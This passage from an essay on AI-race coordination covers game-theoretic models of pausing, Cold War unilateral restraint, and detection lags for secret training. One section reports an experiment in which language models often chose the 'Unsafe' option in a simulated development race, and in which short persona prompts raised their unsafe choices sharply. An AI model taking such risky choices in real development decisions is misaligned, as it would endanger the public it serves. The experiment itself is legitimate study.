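Economists tested this in 2010 at Renmin University in Beijing with 256 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In each of twelve rounds, every player could contribute a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held out, those who had contributed lost their stake. Nobody could gain by holding out when the rest contributed, so the only reason to hold out was doubt that the others would contribute.

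Some groups started at a high stake, usually 14 of the 20 points each player received per round. Others played six rounds at a stake of 2 and then jumped to the high stake. A third set climbed from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 before reaching the high stake. In the last round, all four members contributed in 17% of the groups that started high, 33% of those that jumped and 61% of those that climbed. The slow increase therefore mattered, not just early success at a low stake.

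The experimenters then put everyone into new groups. People who had moved up in gradual steps were at first about 12 percentage points more likely to contribute than the others, but they became less willing when their new partners didn't contribute. Similarly, a developer that has learned to trust one rival might extend some trust to the next, but not for long if that rival doesn't reciprocate.

The players learned only whether everybody had contributed, which makes the result more encouraging for companies that can't observe each other closely. But the players never had to worry that a partner would profit by cheating them. The two experiments suggest that gradual steps can reassure frightened rivals but will not change the mind of a rival that wants to race alone.

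Seeing the other side's move first also changes what people do. In 2001, Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton reported on prisoner's dilemmas in which one player responded to the other's move. The second player was much more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, even though defection always earned more. Cooperation became less common as it got more expensive. A visible first move may therefore sometimes persuade a rival to cooperate even when the financial payoffs look like a prisoner's dilemma. However, executives with a legal duty to investors might be less generous than players in a laboratory.

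### Three first moves between states

Governments have tried unilateral restraint with much more at stake. In three well-documented cases during and just after the Cold War, one superpower moved first without a treaty.

| First move | What the other side could check | Response | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, June 1963 | Atmospheric tests leave radioactive debris that spreads across borders | Soviet conciliatory steps, then a treaty | First step the next day, treaty within two months |
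| Soviet halt to all nuclear tests, August 1985 | Seismographs can pick up underground tests, though small ones are harder to identify | No matching halt, but an invitation to a US test site | More than 20 US tests in the next 19 months |
| US cuts to short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | Some withdrawals, with no agreed inspections | Similar Soviet cuts | About a week |

President John F. Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and resume only if another country did. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic reassurance an important agenda* (2014), Soviet newspapers with a combined circulation of 10 million printed the full speech, and the Soviet government stopped jamming a radio broadcast of it. The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to an unrelated initiative that the United States favoured, and the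 Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later matched Kennedy's move. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

This is close to what Osgood recommended, and the Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But Kennedy also announced in the speech that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the Soviets were not responding to his first move alone. Both sides had also completed large series of tests in 1962 and could stop for a while without much loss.

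### Why one halt failed and another move succeeded

Mikhail Gorbachev got a very different response in 1985. He told President Ronald Reagan in a letter of 28 July that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the halt several times and kept it up until an American test in February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains why Reagan never joined him.

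Reagan's officials thought the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before stopping, while the United States was still modernising its weapons. Reagan said that under a mutual halt America would "not be able to catch up to them". Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct American research on missile defence, and Soviet documents suggest that this was part of his thinking.

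The halt did not provide for inspection, and officials remembered that Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed three years later. Gorbachev also announced the halt publicly the day after he sent the letter, which officials took as a sign that he wanted publicity and did not expect an agreement.

President George H. W. Bush was more careful in September 1991. He sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and telephoned Gorbachev the same day, before announcing his plans on television. Bush promised to eliminate all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and to remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October. In January 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, who by then led Russia, each announced further measures.

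Bush was also in a much easier position. Relations were good, both countries had finished modernising their weapons, and both wanted to save money. After a failed coup in August, he was worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and some in his military already wanted to get rid of the weapons he gave up. The friendlier approach, the good relationship and the size of the cuts may all have contributed to the quick response, as Bidgood and Revill point out, but three cases aren't enough to show which mattered most.

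The response in 1991 was fast, but the cuts to short-range weapons never became legally binding, and neither side agreed to inspections. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2000) cited how Russia had carried out its part as a reason to doubt that parallel unilateral cuts would be enough for long-range weapons.

The 1985 halt still helped to revive talks on testing. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, the two countries visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties limiting tests. Some scholars also think Gorbachev's persistence slowly reduced Western distrust. A company whose pause goes unanswered may gain similar benefits, but years later, when they might be of little use in a race measured in months.

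Bidgood and Revill conclude that a unilateral measure is more likely to be matched if it requires a sacrifice and is hard to reverse. Osgood's advice and the arithmetic of the revocable pause instead favour steps that are easy to undo. Being able to undo a step protects the side that moves first, but makes it harder to show the other side that the step is more than a gesture. A company could combine the two approaches by making a short pause difficult to cancel before its end date but allowing it to lapse afterwards.

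### How companies differ from superpowers

A superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons could stop testing for a year and still deter an attack, even if its rival kept testing and gained some ground. A developer that stops while others continue may lose customers and staff, and could permanently lose a much larger share of what it has. In the earlier terms, the states were closer to the case that needs only q = 0.2, and companies may be closer to the case that needs 0.43 or more.

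The 1991 cuts also removed weapons that both armed forces could do without, but AI companies would be giving up development of the product they hope will earn their future income. The closest equivalent to Bush's move would be for a developer to abandon a dangerous line of research with little commercial value. Rivals might match that quickly, but it would do little to slow the race.

A frontier developer also has several rivals to watch, whereas each superpower had one. A nuclear test is a distinct event that instruments can detect from far away, but outsiders may be unable to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work.

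American AI companies, however, share a government that could require all of them to do what one has done voluntarily, while superpowers have no such authority above them. Even so, one state's first move sometimes influenced the other's legislators when it had not persuaded the president. After Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to nuclear tests in October 1991, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to stop American tests for a year, and it became law in October 1992.

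### The order of Amodei's plan

Amodei's three-step plan, published in September 2026, begins with embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

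The plan starts with the step that is least risky for a company. A company that admits evaluators can keep developing at full speed, so it loses little if no other company follows. For the same reason, admitting evaluators gives little evidence of whether the company would slow down. The step is useful mainly because it makes later steps visible.

Visibility can make a large difference. Suppose a company puts q at 60%, but only half of the rivals willing to follow would believe that its pause was real. The chance of a response is then 30%. That is above the 20% needed for a pause the company can end after a quarter of the period without lasting loss, but below the 43% needed if the pause does lasting damage of 1 and the 50% needed if the company can't resume. If evaluators convinced 90% of willing rivals, the chance would be 54%, which is enough in all three cases.

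So the case for verifying first is strong for long or damaging pauses and weak for short ones that a company can easily reverse. Anthropic's later decisions were consistent with this. It admitted METR's evaluators in October and delayed its next pretraining run for a limited time in November, without waiting for every rival to admit evaluators.

History offers some support for starting with verification. In 1985 the United States made a counteroffer inviting Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, and the two countries eventually made progress by measuring tests together. But this took about three years, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the original offer as a distraction from American reluctance to stop testing. A developer could use evaluators in the way TASS described, inviting inspection while putting off any decision to slow down. Setting a date by which inspections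 should lead to a specific limit would make this harder.

Access can also be one-sided. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure its rivals, but they can't tell Anthropic whether those rivals have responded to a pause. Anthropic would learn this only if the rivals admitted evaluators too. This is a good reason for governments to require other developers to match the first step, as Amodei has called on them to do, since a company that can see what its rivals are doing can end an unanswered pause sooner.

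The second step, democratic coordination, depends more on the third, global coordination, than their order suggests. Suppose joint restraint by American companies is worth only 2.5 to each of them, instead of 4, because Chinese developers keep racing and catch up. A company that values racing alone at 3 would then do better to race, even after seeing its American rival stop. Even if the companies trusted one another completely, democratic coordination could fail because they expected global coordination to fail. Early talks with China might therefore make the second step easier, so the plan's flexibility about order is an advantage.

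The third step is also the biggest and the hardest to check, so the plan resembles the steeply rising schedule above, with most of the risk at the end. Dividing global coordination into smaller parts would be safer. Governments might begin by exchanging reports of serious incidents, then jointly test verification methods, and limit large training runs only after those methods had worked.

### Whether the leader should move first

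A company with a real lead can usually bear the loss from moving first more easily. If it is three months ahead and stops for six weeks while its rival continues, it will still be six weeks ahead. A company three months behind that did the same would end up four and a half months behind. If the leader's lasting loss were 0.25 and the laggard's 1, and each could resume after a quarter of the period, the leader would need q to be about 0.27 and the laggard 0.43.

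But a rival that is behind has the most to gain by ignoring the leader's pause, because it might overtake. So although the leader needs a lower q, its rival may be less willing to pause. The leader also loses the advantage of a lower q if its lead is shorter than the pause, and leads at the frontier may often be that short.

The historical cases slightly favor having the leader move first. The United States did so in 1963, when it had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and again in 1991, when it was much the stronger power. The Soviet Union responded quickly both times. In 1985 the Soviet Union, which appeared to have finished its own nuclear tests, asked the United States to stop halfway through its tests, and the United States did not stop. AI developers could easily repeat that mistake. If a company has just completed a powerful model and invites everybody to stop,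 its rivals may reasonably conclude that it wants to preserve its lead.

Bidgood and Revill suggest moving when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation. For AI companies, that might mean waiting until several had just finished training a new generation of models. Companies would give up less by pausing then, so a pause would be easier to match but weaker evidence of anyone's intentions.

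Alternatively, the leader could stop now and ask each rival to stop when it reached the same level of capability, as judged by evaluators. Rivals could no longer complain that they were being frozen in second place, and the leader would show it was willing to give up something valuable. But the leader would lose its lead even if everybody kept their word, which supporters of Plan C would regard as a serious drawback. The evaluators would also need a measure of capability that all the companies accepted.

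A company can open itself to inspection before settling this. A company in third place can admit evaluators or file its training schedule with an outsider without falling further behind. If the leader then paused, it could more easily tell whether that company had paused too.

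## When restraint pays for each rival

A company can treat a decision about whether to pause for a few weeks as a single exchange. But frontier developers compete with the same few rivals year after year, and each can respond next year to what the others did this year. This can make restraint profitable even for a company that cares only about its own earnings.

### Repeated play and the finishing line

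Suppose two companies play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once a year. They earn 4 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, and a company that races alone earns 5. Each follows a grim trigger rule, holding back until the other races and then racing for good. Let d be the value a company puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Holding back is worth 4/(1 − d) in total, while cheating brings 5 this year and 2 in every later year, for a total of 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if d ≥ 1/3. At d = 0.9, holding back is worth 40 and cheating is worth 23.

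Joint racing is also an equilibrium, because neither company gains by holding back alone. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This result is weaker if one company can win the race outright. Suppose a company that races alone for a year has a chance w of gaining a lead its rival can never overcome, and that such a lead is worth 100. Cheating is then worth 5 + 0.9 × (100w + 20(1 − w)), or 23 + 72w. Once w exceeds about 24%, cheating is worth more than 40, and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it because the cheater may never face retaliation.

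### A rivalry with a shared disaster

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no finish line. Fudenberg and Koh assume two firms that care only about their own profits and can change speed at any moment. One unit of capability is what a firm develops in a year at full speed. Each extra unit raises the firm's own profits at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance equally.

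Only the more advanced firm's capability affects the risk. There is no danger as long as that capability stays at or below the safety threshold, which rises at speed g. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate of disaster per year.

For example, let α be 0.2, β be 0.1 and g be 0.5, and let both firms discount future profits at 15% a year. They start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow by 5% a year without risk, and each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard h adds to the discount rate, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + h) times its current annual profit. Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing when the hazard is 5% a year or more.

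| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | 18% |
| 5% | 10.0 | 10 | 39% |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | 55% |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | 70% |

The last column shows how much danger profit-maximising firms might accept. At a hazard just below 5%, they would rather race together than pace together, even though the race has a more than one-in-three chance of destroying both within a decade, because faster growth in the meantime makes up for the risk.

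The hazard in the table is flat, but it might rise as capabilities pull further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard, the flat rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the changing hazard. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 0.67 percentage points with each year of racing. With the numbers above, the effective hazard is 5%, even though the actual hazard takes seven and a half years to reach that level.

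### Three ranges of risk

Fudenberg and Koh's main result concerns strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety threshold, and not on who did what in the past. The result has two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), always racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do firms that are level on the threshold pace forever.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
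- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

In the example, the cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year if both firms slow down and 10% if only one does. When both slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points of annual profit growth but gains back 5 because its rival has slowed too. The net loss is 5 points, so removing a hazard of 5% is enough to justify it. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing loses the full 10 points, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10%.

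The width of the range in which trust matters is therefore (1 − g)β, the benefit a firm gets from its rival's slowdown. If β rose to 0.15 and nothing else changed, the lower cutoff would fall to 2.5% while the upper one stayed at 10%. More intense rivalry would thus increase the gain from slowing together without increasing either firm's incentive to slow alone.

Public statements hint at which range the companies think they are in. In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model with pacing, a firm that puts the risk below the lower cutoff would prefer everyone to race, so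 these answers suggest that both men put it higher. But the answers committed neither man to anything, and by November Amodei was calling a pause undesirable.

### What an unanswered slowdown loses

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Once they are level on the safety threshold, both pace. The leader therefore moves first and can't see whether the rival will reciprocate until the rival has caught up.

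Suppose the leader in the example is on the threshold, half a year ahead, and the hazard above the threshold is 8%. If it races forever, its total value is 7.69 times its current annual profit. If it paces, the rival catches up after a year. The leader's total value is then 9.54 times its current annual profit if the rival paces too, and 7.55 times if the rival races on and the leader resumes racing. Pacing therefore loses the leader only 0.14 times its annual profit if the rival doesn't reciprocate, so it is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 7% chance that the rival will.

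At a hazard of 6%, the same calculation requires a chance of at least 43%, because racing is worth more and joint pacing improves on it by less. So a company that considers AI moderately dangerous may need much more trust to move first than one that considers it only slightly more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers in which an unanswered slowdown reduces the leader's value by about 1.5%.

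These losses are small because the leader can see immediately whether its rival is pacing, and because it loses only its half-year lead. If customers left permanently, or if the leader fell behind before noticing that its rival was racing, it would need to trust its rival more to slow down.

Delaying restraint too long can also make it unattractive. Firms already above the threshold remain in danger while they pause for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 8%, two level firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about 2.3 years. If the pause had to be longer, both would rather race, although they would have preferred to pace if they had started earlier.

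Faster safety progress helps by shortening the wait and lowering both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 3% and 6%. Firms would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Patience also helps if the hazard rises over time, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years of a race.

### Retaliation and the option to pause alone

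Firms could also use threats based on past conduct, such as the grim trigger, but in this model those threats don't extend pacing to lower levels of risk. A firm that races from the threshold already determines the frontier, so it faces no more danger than it would in a joint race, and it earns at least as much as it would there, whatever its rival does. No punishment can therefore make it worse off than joint racing would. If joint racing is better for the firms than joint pacing, they cannot keep each other pacing by threatening to race.

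Threats also don't necessarily make cooperation safer. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's own development raises its profits fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms earn more by taking turns developing at a risky level than they would by pacing.

A firm can also protect itself to some extent by pausing alone, which limits how dangerous an equilibrium can be. Suppose two firms are level on the threshold and one stops. The other then decides how much risk both face. A disaster would end its own profits too, so it has a reason to let safety catch up before going further, which also protects the firm that stopped.

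Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to calculate a minimum payoff that each firm can secure. They start from what a firm could get by racing and work backwards. If one firm can secure more than its racing payoff at a later point, it has more to lose from an earlier disaster and more reason to be careful. Its caution also protects its rival, so the rival can secure a higher payoff by pausing at the earlier point, and so on.

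The minimum each firm can guarantee itself limits the danger, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the two firms could earn at most 10 each on average if there were no disaster, and each can guarantee itself 7 by its own choice of strategy. An outcome with a 40% chance of immediate disaster would give them at most 6 on average. At least one firm would then get less than 7 and would change its strategy, so this outcome can't be an equilibrium.

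The actual result puts an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, even when firms use complicated threats. But it applies only if the firms start level on the threshold, the discount rate is higher than α, and safety advances at more than half of full speed. The running example doesn't meet the last two conditions. The limit may also be high, so the result doesn't show that competition makes AI safe.

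### When progress is hidden

So far, we have assumed that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, companies keep new AI models in-house for some time, which creates a detection lag between a secret advance and its discovery by others. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms see each other's AI models only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag. Profits and risk in this version also depend on deployed AI models.

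A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival responds. If the rival takes two years to respond and paces at half speed until then, the lead reaches one year's work at full speed. The rival then races too, but cannot close the gap while both move at the same speed. A firm will keep pacing only if the lead is worth less to it than what it would lose by starting a race between them.

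| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.1% | About ten weeks |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

When the lag is longer than this, the firms again face something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each would cheat if it expected the other to pace. Above the upper cutoff, the lag does not matter, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival races.

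The lags in the middle of the table look long because the example uses modest growth rates. If profits responded to capability ten times as strongly, and the discount rate and the hazard were also ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, so the 2.1 years would shrink to 11 weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before deployment. In their model, a company can benefit from revealing its progress to its rivals, because they can then trust it enough to keep pacing. In the one-decision models discussed earlier, by contrast, information about capabilities can increase the risk.

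### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that a firm that stops can never start again, and that the danger comes only from developing new technology, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a point beyond which neither will go. At that point, each firm would rather stop than push ahead of a rival that has stopped. Either firm can therefore safely stop first, because its rival will see this and stop too.

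The authors extend this argument to more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop, and the last firm left will also prefer to stop. This is a strong argument for moving first, but it requires every firm to be sure that the others are rational and will react at once.

If news that a firm has stopped development travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival found out. Faster news rules out these equilibria, but each firm then wants to be the second to stop, so development can still go somewhat too far.

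Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. The paper studies this in a setting where two rational firms would always prefer to stop together. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both developers stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it. A developer that expects to hear soon that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the news before stopping itself, but if both wait, neither stops. A developer that opens itself to inspection may therefore need to say when it will act, so that better information doesn't just encourage everyone to wait.

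### What the models leave out

The largest uncertainty is how much profit companies would give up by pacing. In the example, joint racing raises profits by 10% a year. If it doubled them each year instead, α − β would be about 0.69, and the hazard would have to reach about 35% a year before joint pacing was as good as joint racing. Such growth couldn't continue for long, and the model gives sensible values only if firms discount the future faster than their profits grow. Still, companies in a boom may need to see a much greater danger before pacing looks profitable.

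The models also assume that both firms agree about the risk. Suppose one firm in the example estimates the hazard at 12% and the other at 3%. The first would slow down even if its rival kept racing, but the second wouldn't slow down under any agreement. It would soon overtake the first firm and expose both to the hazard. Because only the leader's capability affects the risk, the first firm would then have no reason to stay slow and would race too. Evidence that raised the second firm's estimate above 5% could do more to encourage restraint than a promise from the first firm.

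Much of the harm from a real accident may fall on outsiders. If only one disaster in four would put the companies out of business, an 8% hazard to society would be a 2% hazard to the companies, and they would race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took social losses into account. Liability could have the same effect by making companies pay for harm to others.

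In the pacing model, firms also have no control over safety progress. A real company can speed it up by moving staff to safety research, as Anthropic did during its pretraining delay, and this would lower both cutoffs. But its rivals would benefit from published safety research without funding it, so each company might do too little. Some safety work may require studying more capable models, in which case g would fall when development slowed. Nobody can measure the safety threshold precisely, so two companies that both intend to pace along it may disagree about where it is.

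Pacing would be harder with more than two firms. If four developers pace and a fifth races ahead, the danger is the same as if the fifth were racing alone, and the other four have given up growth without removing that danger. The argument about stopping for good covers several firms, but only when all of them see and respond to each other immediately.

Whether a model assumes a finishing line affects which companies are most likely to hold back. In the pacing model, two evenly matched firms can hold back together because neither has a lead to protect. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a contest between states, near-equality encourages racing instead, because each state decides only once and a small advantage can settle who wins. Companies that expect AI to remain a competitive industry are closer to the pacing model, while those that expect one developer to become dominant are closer to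 Roussel and colleagues' model.

### How people behave in an idealised race

People often don't make the calculated choices that theory suggests firms might make. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

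Each player earned 1 point per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds of a race with a 90% maximum had a 45% chance of a setback.

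When the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, two players who were always unsafe could expect only about 7 points each, compared with 59 each for two who were always safe. But players still had a strong incentive to cheat slightly. In a nine-round race against someone who was always safe, a single unsafe choice would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and was worth about 99 points on average.

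From the second round on, people chose Safe 36% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 44% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict how safely they played.

In Domingos and Han's fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. This suggests that first moves, safe or unsafe, can influence how a rivalry develops.

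These patterns are weaker evidence than the failed predictions because the researchers looked for them after seeing the results. The effect of the opponent's choice also shrinks, from 1.8 times the odds to 1.3, in an analysis that allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout. The title's claim about falling behind has even weaker support, because being ahead made players clearly less likely to choose Unsafe in only one version of the main analysis, and only when both players had just chosen Safe.

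The most discouraging result for companies is that people chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they could see every move. But the players couldn't talk, make binding promises or agree to a pause, and Domingos and Han suggest testing those options next.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table compares five of the models with the human players at each level of maximum risk.

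| Share of Safe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from round two | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 42% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 37% |

GPT-5-nano nearly always chose Safe and hardly responded to the risk, while the Gemini models chose Safe more often as the risk increased. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Safe 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 67% of the time. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and Safe when it was high. This fits the joint payoffs, since two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones at a maximum risk of 10% and much worse at 90%.

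Models with similar average safety could also be following different rules. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Sonnet 5 would do next, but it did little to predict GPT-5-nano's choices. A first move can influence a rival that copies what others do, but not one that ignores them, even if both are equally safe on average.

Short instructions changed the models' behaviour much more than the risk did. Telling a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the models in the table.

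The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using only the two GPT models in the table. Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of players increased. Since the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed too, these results don't show how an additional competitor would affect a real race.

Neither experiment tests the central idea of the pacing model, because a setback harmed only the player who had it. A player who always played safe risked only losing the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's disaster destroys both firms, so a firm can't make itself safe by holding back. But the leader also has a reason to slow down, and doing so protects its rival. The players in these experiments had no such common interest. A closer test would have players share the danger, let them pause, and vary how long each had to wait to see the other's move.

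## How long restraint can last before a secret advance pays

The people in those race experiments saw each other's moves after every round, but a developer can train a model in secret for months. A company that holds back therefore needs to know how long a rival could race unseen before it would be too late to respond.

How long restraint can last depends on four lengths of time. A leader's lead is how long ago it had the capability its follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stood still. The detection lag runs from the start of a secret advance to its discovery. The response window runs from the same start to the last point at which the other side can still act before the advance becomes decisive. If drawing level is decisive, the window equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart development. With a catch-up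 time of 12 months and two months to restart, the window is ten months, so a detection lag of eight months is safe but eleven is too long.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out these times for two rival states that pause AI development. In his model, the follower is six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning the leader's ideas through channels such as published work and copied techniques. As it closes in on a halted leader, it has less left to copy, so its progress slows.

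Suppose the leader halts when the follower is 6 units behind and advancing 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. Copying closes a share δ = 13.3% of the gap each month, so it adds only 0.4 units a month once the gap is down to 3 units. The catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the halt. Here u is 4, so catching up takes ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. A follower that advanced 1 unit a month entirely through its own research would need only six.

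In Gan's fuller model, where research speeds up as AI improves, copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this figure as the amount of copying that would make the six-month lead consistent with the 12-month catch-up time. Both of those numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 81% is no more reliable than they are.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

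A pause in training doesn't stop chip deliveries. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do research twice as fast as one that starts when the pause does. In the simple example, the follower's own research would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 units a month after one year and to 0.8 after two. Its catch-up time would fall to about 8.2 months and then 5.2, compared with 8.6 and 5.7 in the fuller model.

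The gap between the two states' known models doesn't change during the pause, so it is a poor guide to how much time remains. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough when the pause begins but too slow a year later.

### What both sides will pay to catch a cheat

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would sign such an agreement and keep it. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, while the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement has to meet three conditions:

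- Monitoring must deter cheating. A cheat that is caught in time falls back to the 1.0 of a race. If the chance of catching it is p, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which is no more than 2.5 when p is at least 32%.
- Both governments must want to enter. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.
- The response must be credible. A government that discovers cheating must do better by restarting (1.0) than by continuing to wait (0.6).

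A low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a cheater also risks losing the benefits of the pause. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the two sides would need about six times as much monitoring, which would lower each side's payoff by 5.2, far more than the pause is worth.

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. Each government's monitoring cost rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.46 after 18 months and 1.80 after 24. The cost passes the limit of 1.5 at month 18.9, after which at least one government would rather race than pay for it.

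| Version of the example | Shortest catch-up time that works | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | 13.8 months | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation doesn't really fail at month 31.8, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and by then the leader will restart before a cheater could catch up.

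Even when all three conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium too. Governments that expect each other to cheat will both do so.

### How much weight the dates can bear

The calibration is illustrative. Gan assumes the national payoffs, giving survival a value of 1 and control of advanced AI a further value of 4, and says that neither number is based on evidence. Small changes can move the dates a lot. If the leader expected 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

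The assumed risks matter even more. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both sides race, but in Gan's own model of AI development it is 80%. At 80%, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to each side, while waiting would be worth at least 0. A government that discovered cheating would therefore keep waiting, and its rival would know this. The threat to race in response becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement fails almost at once because the benefit of a pause is too small to justify the monitoring.

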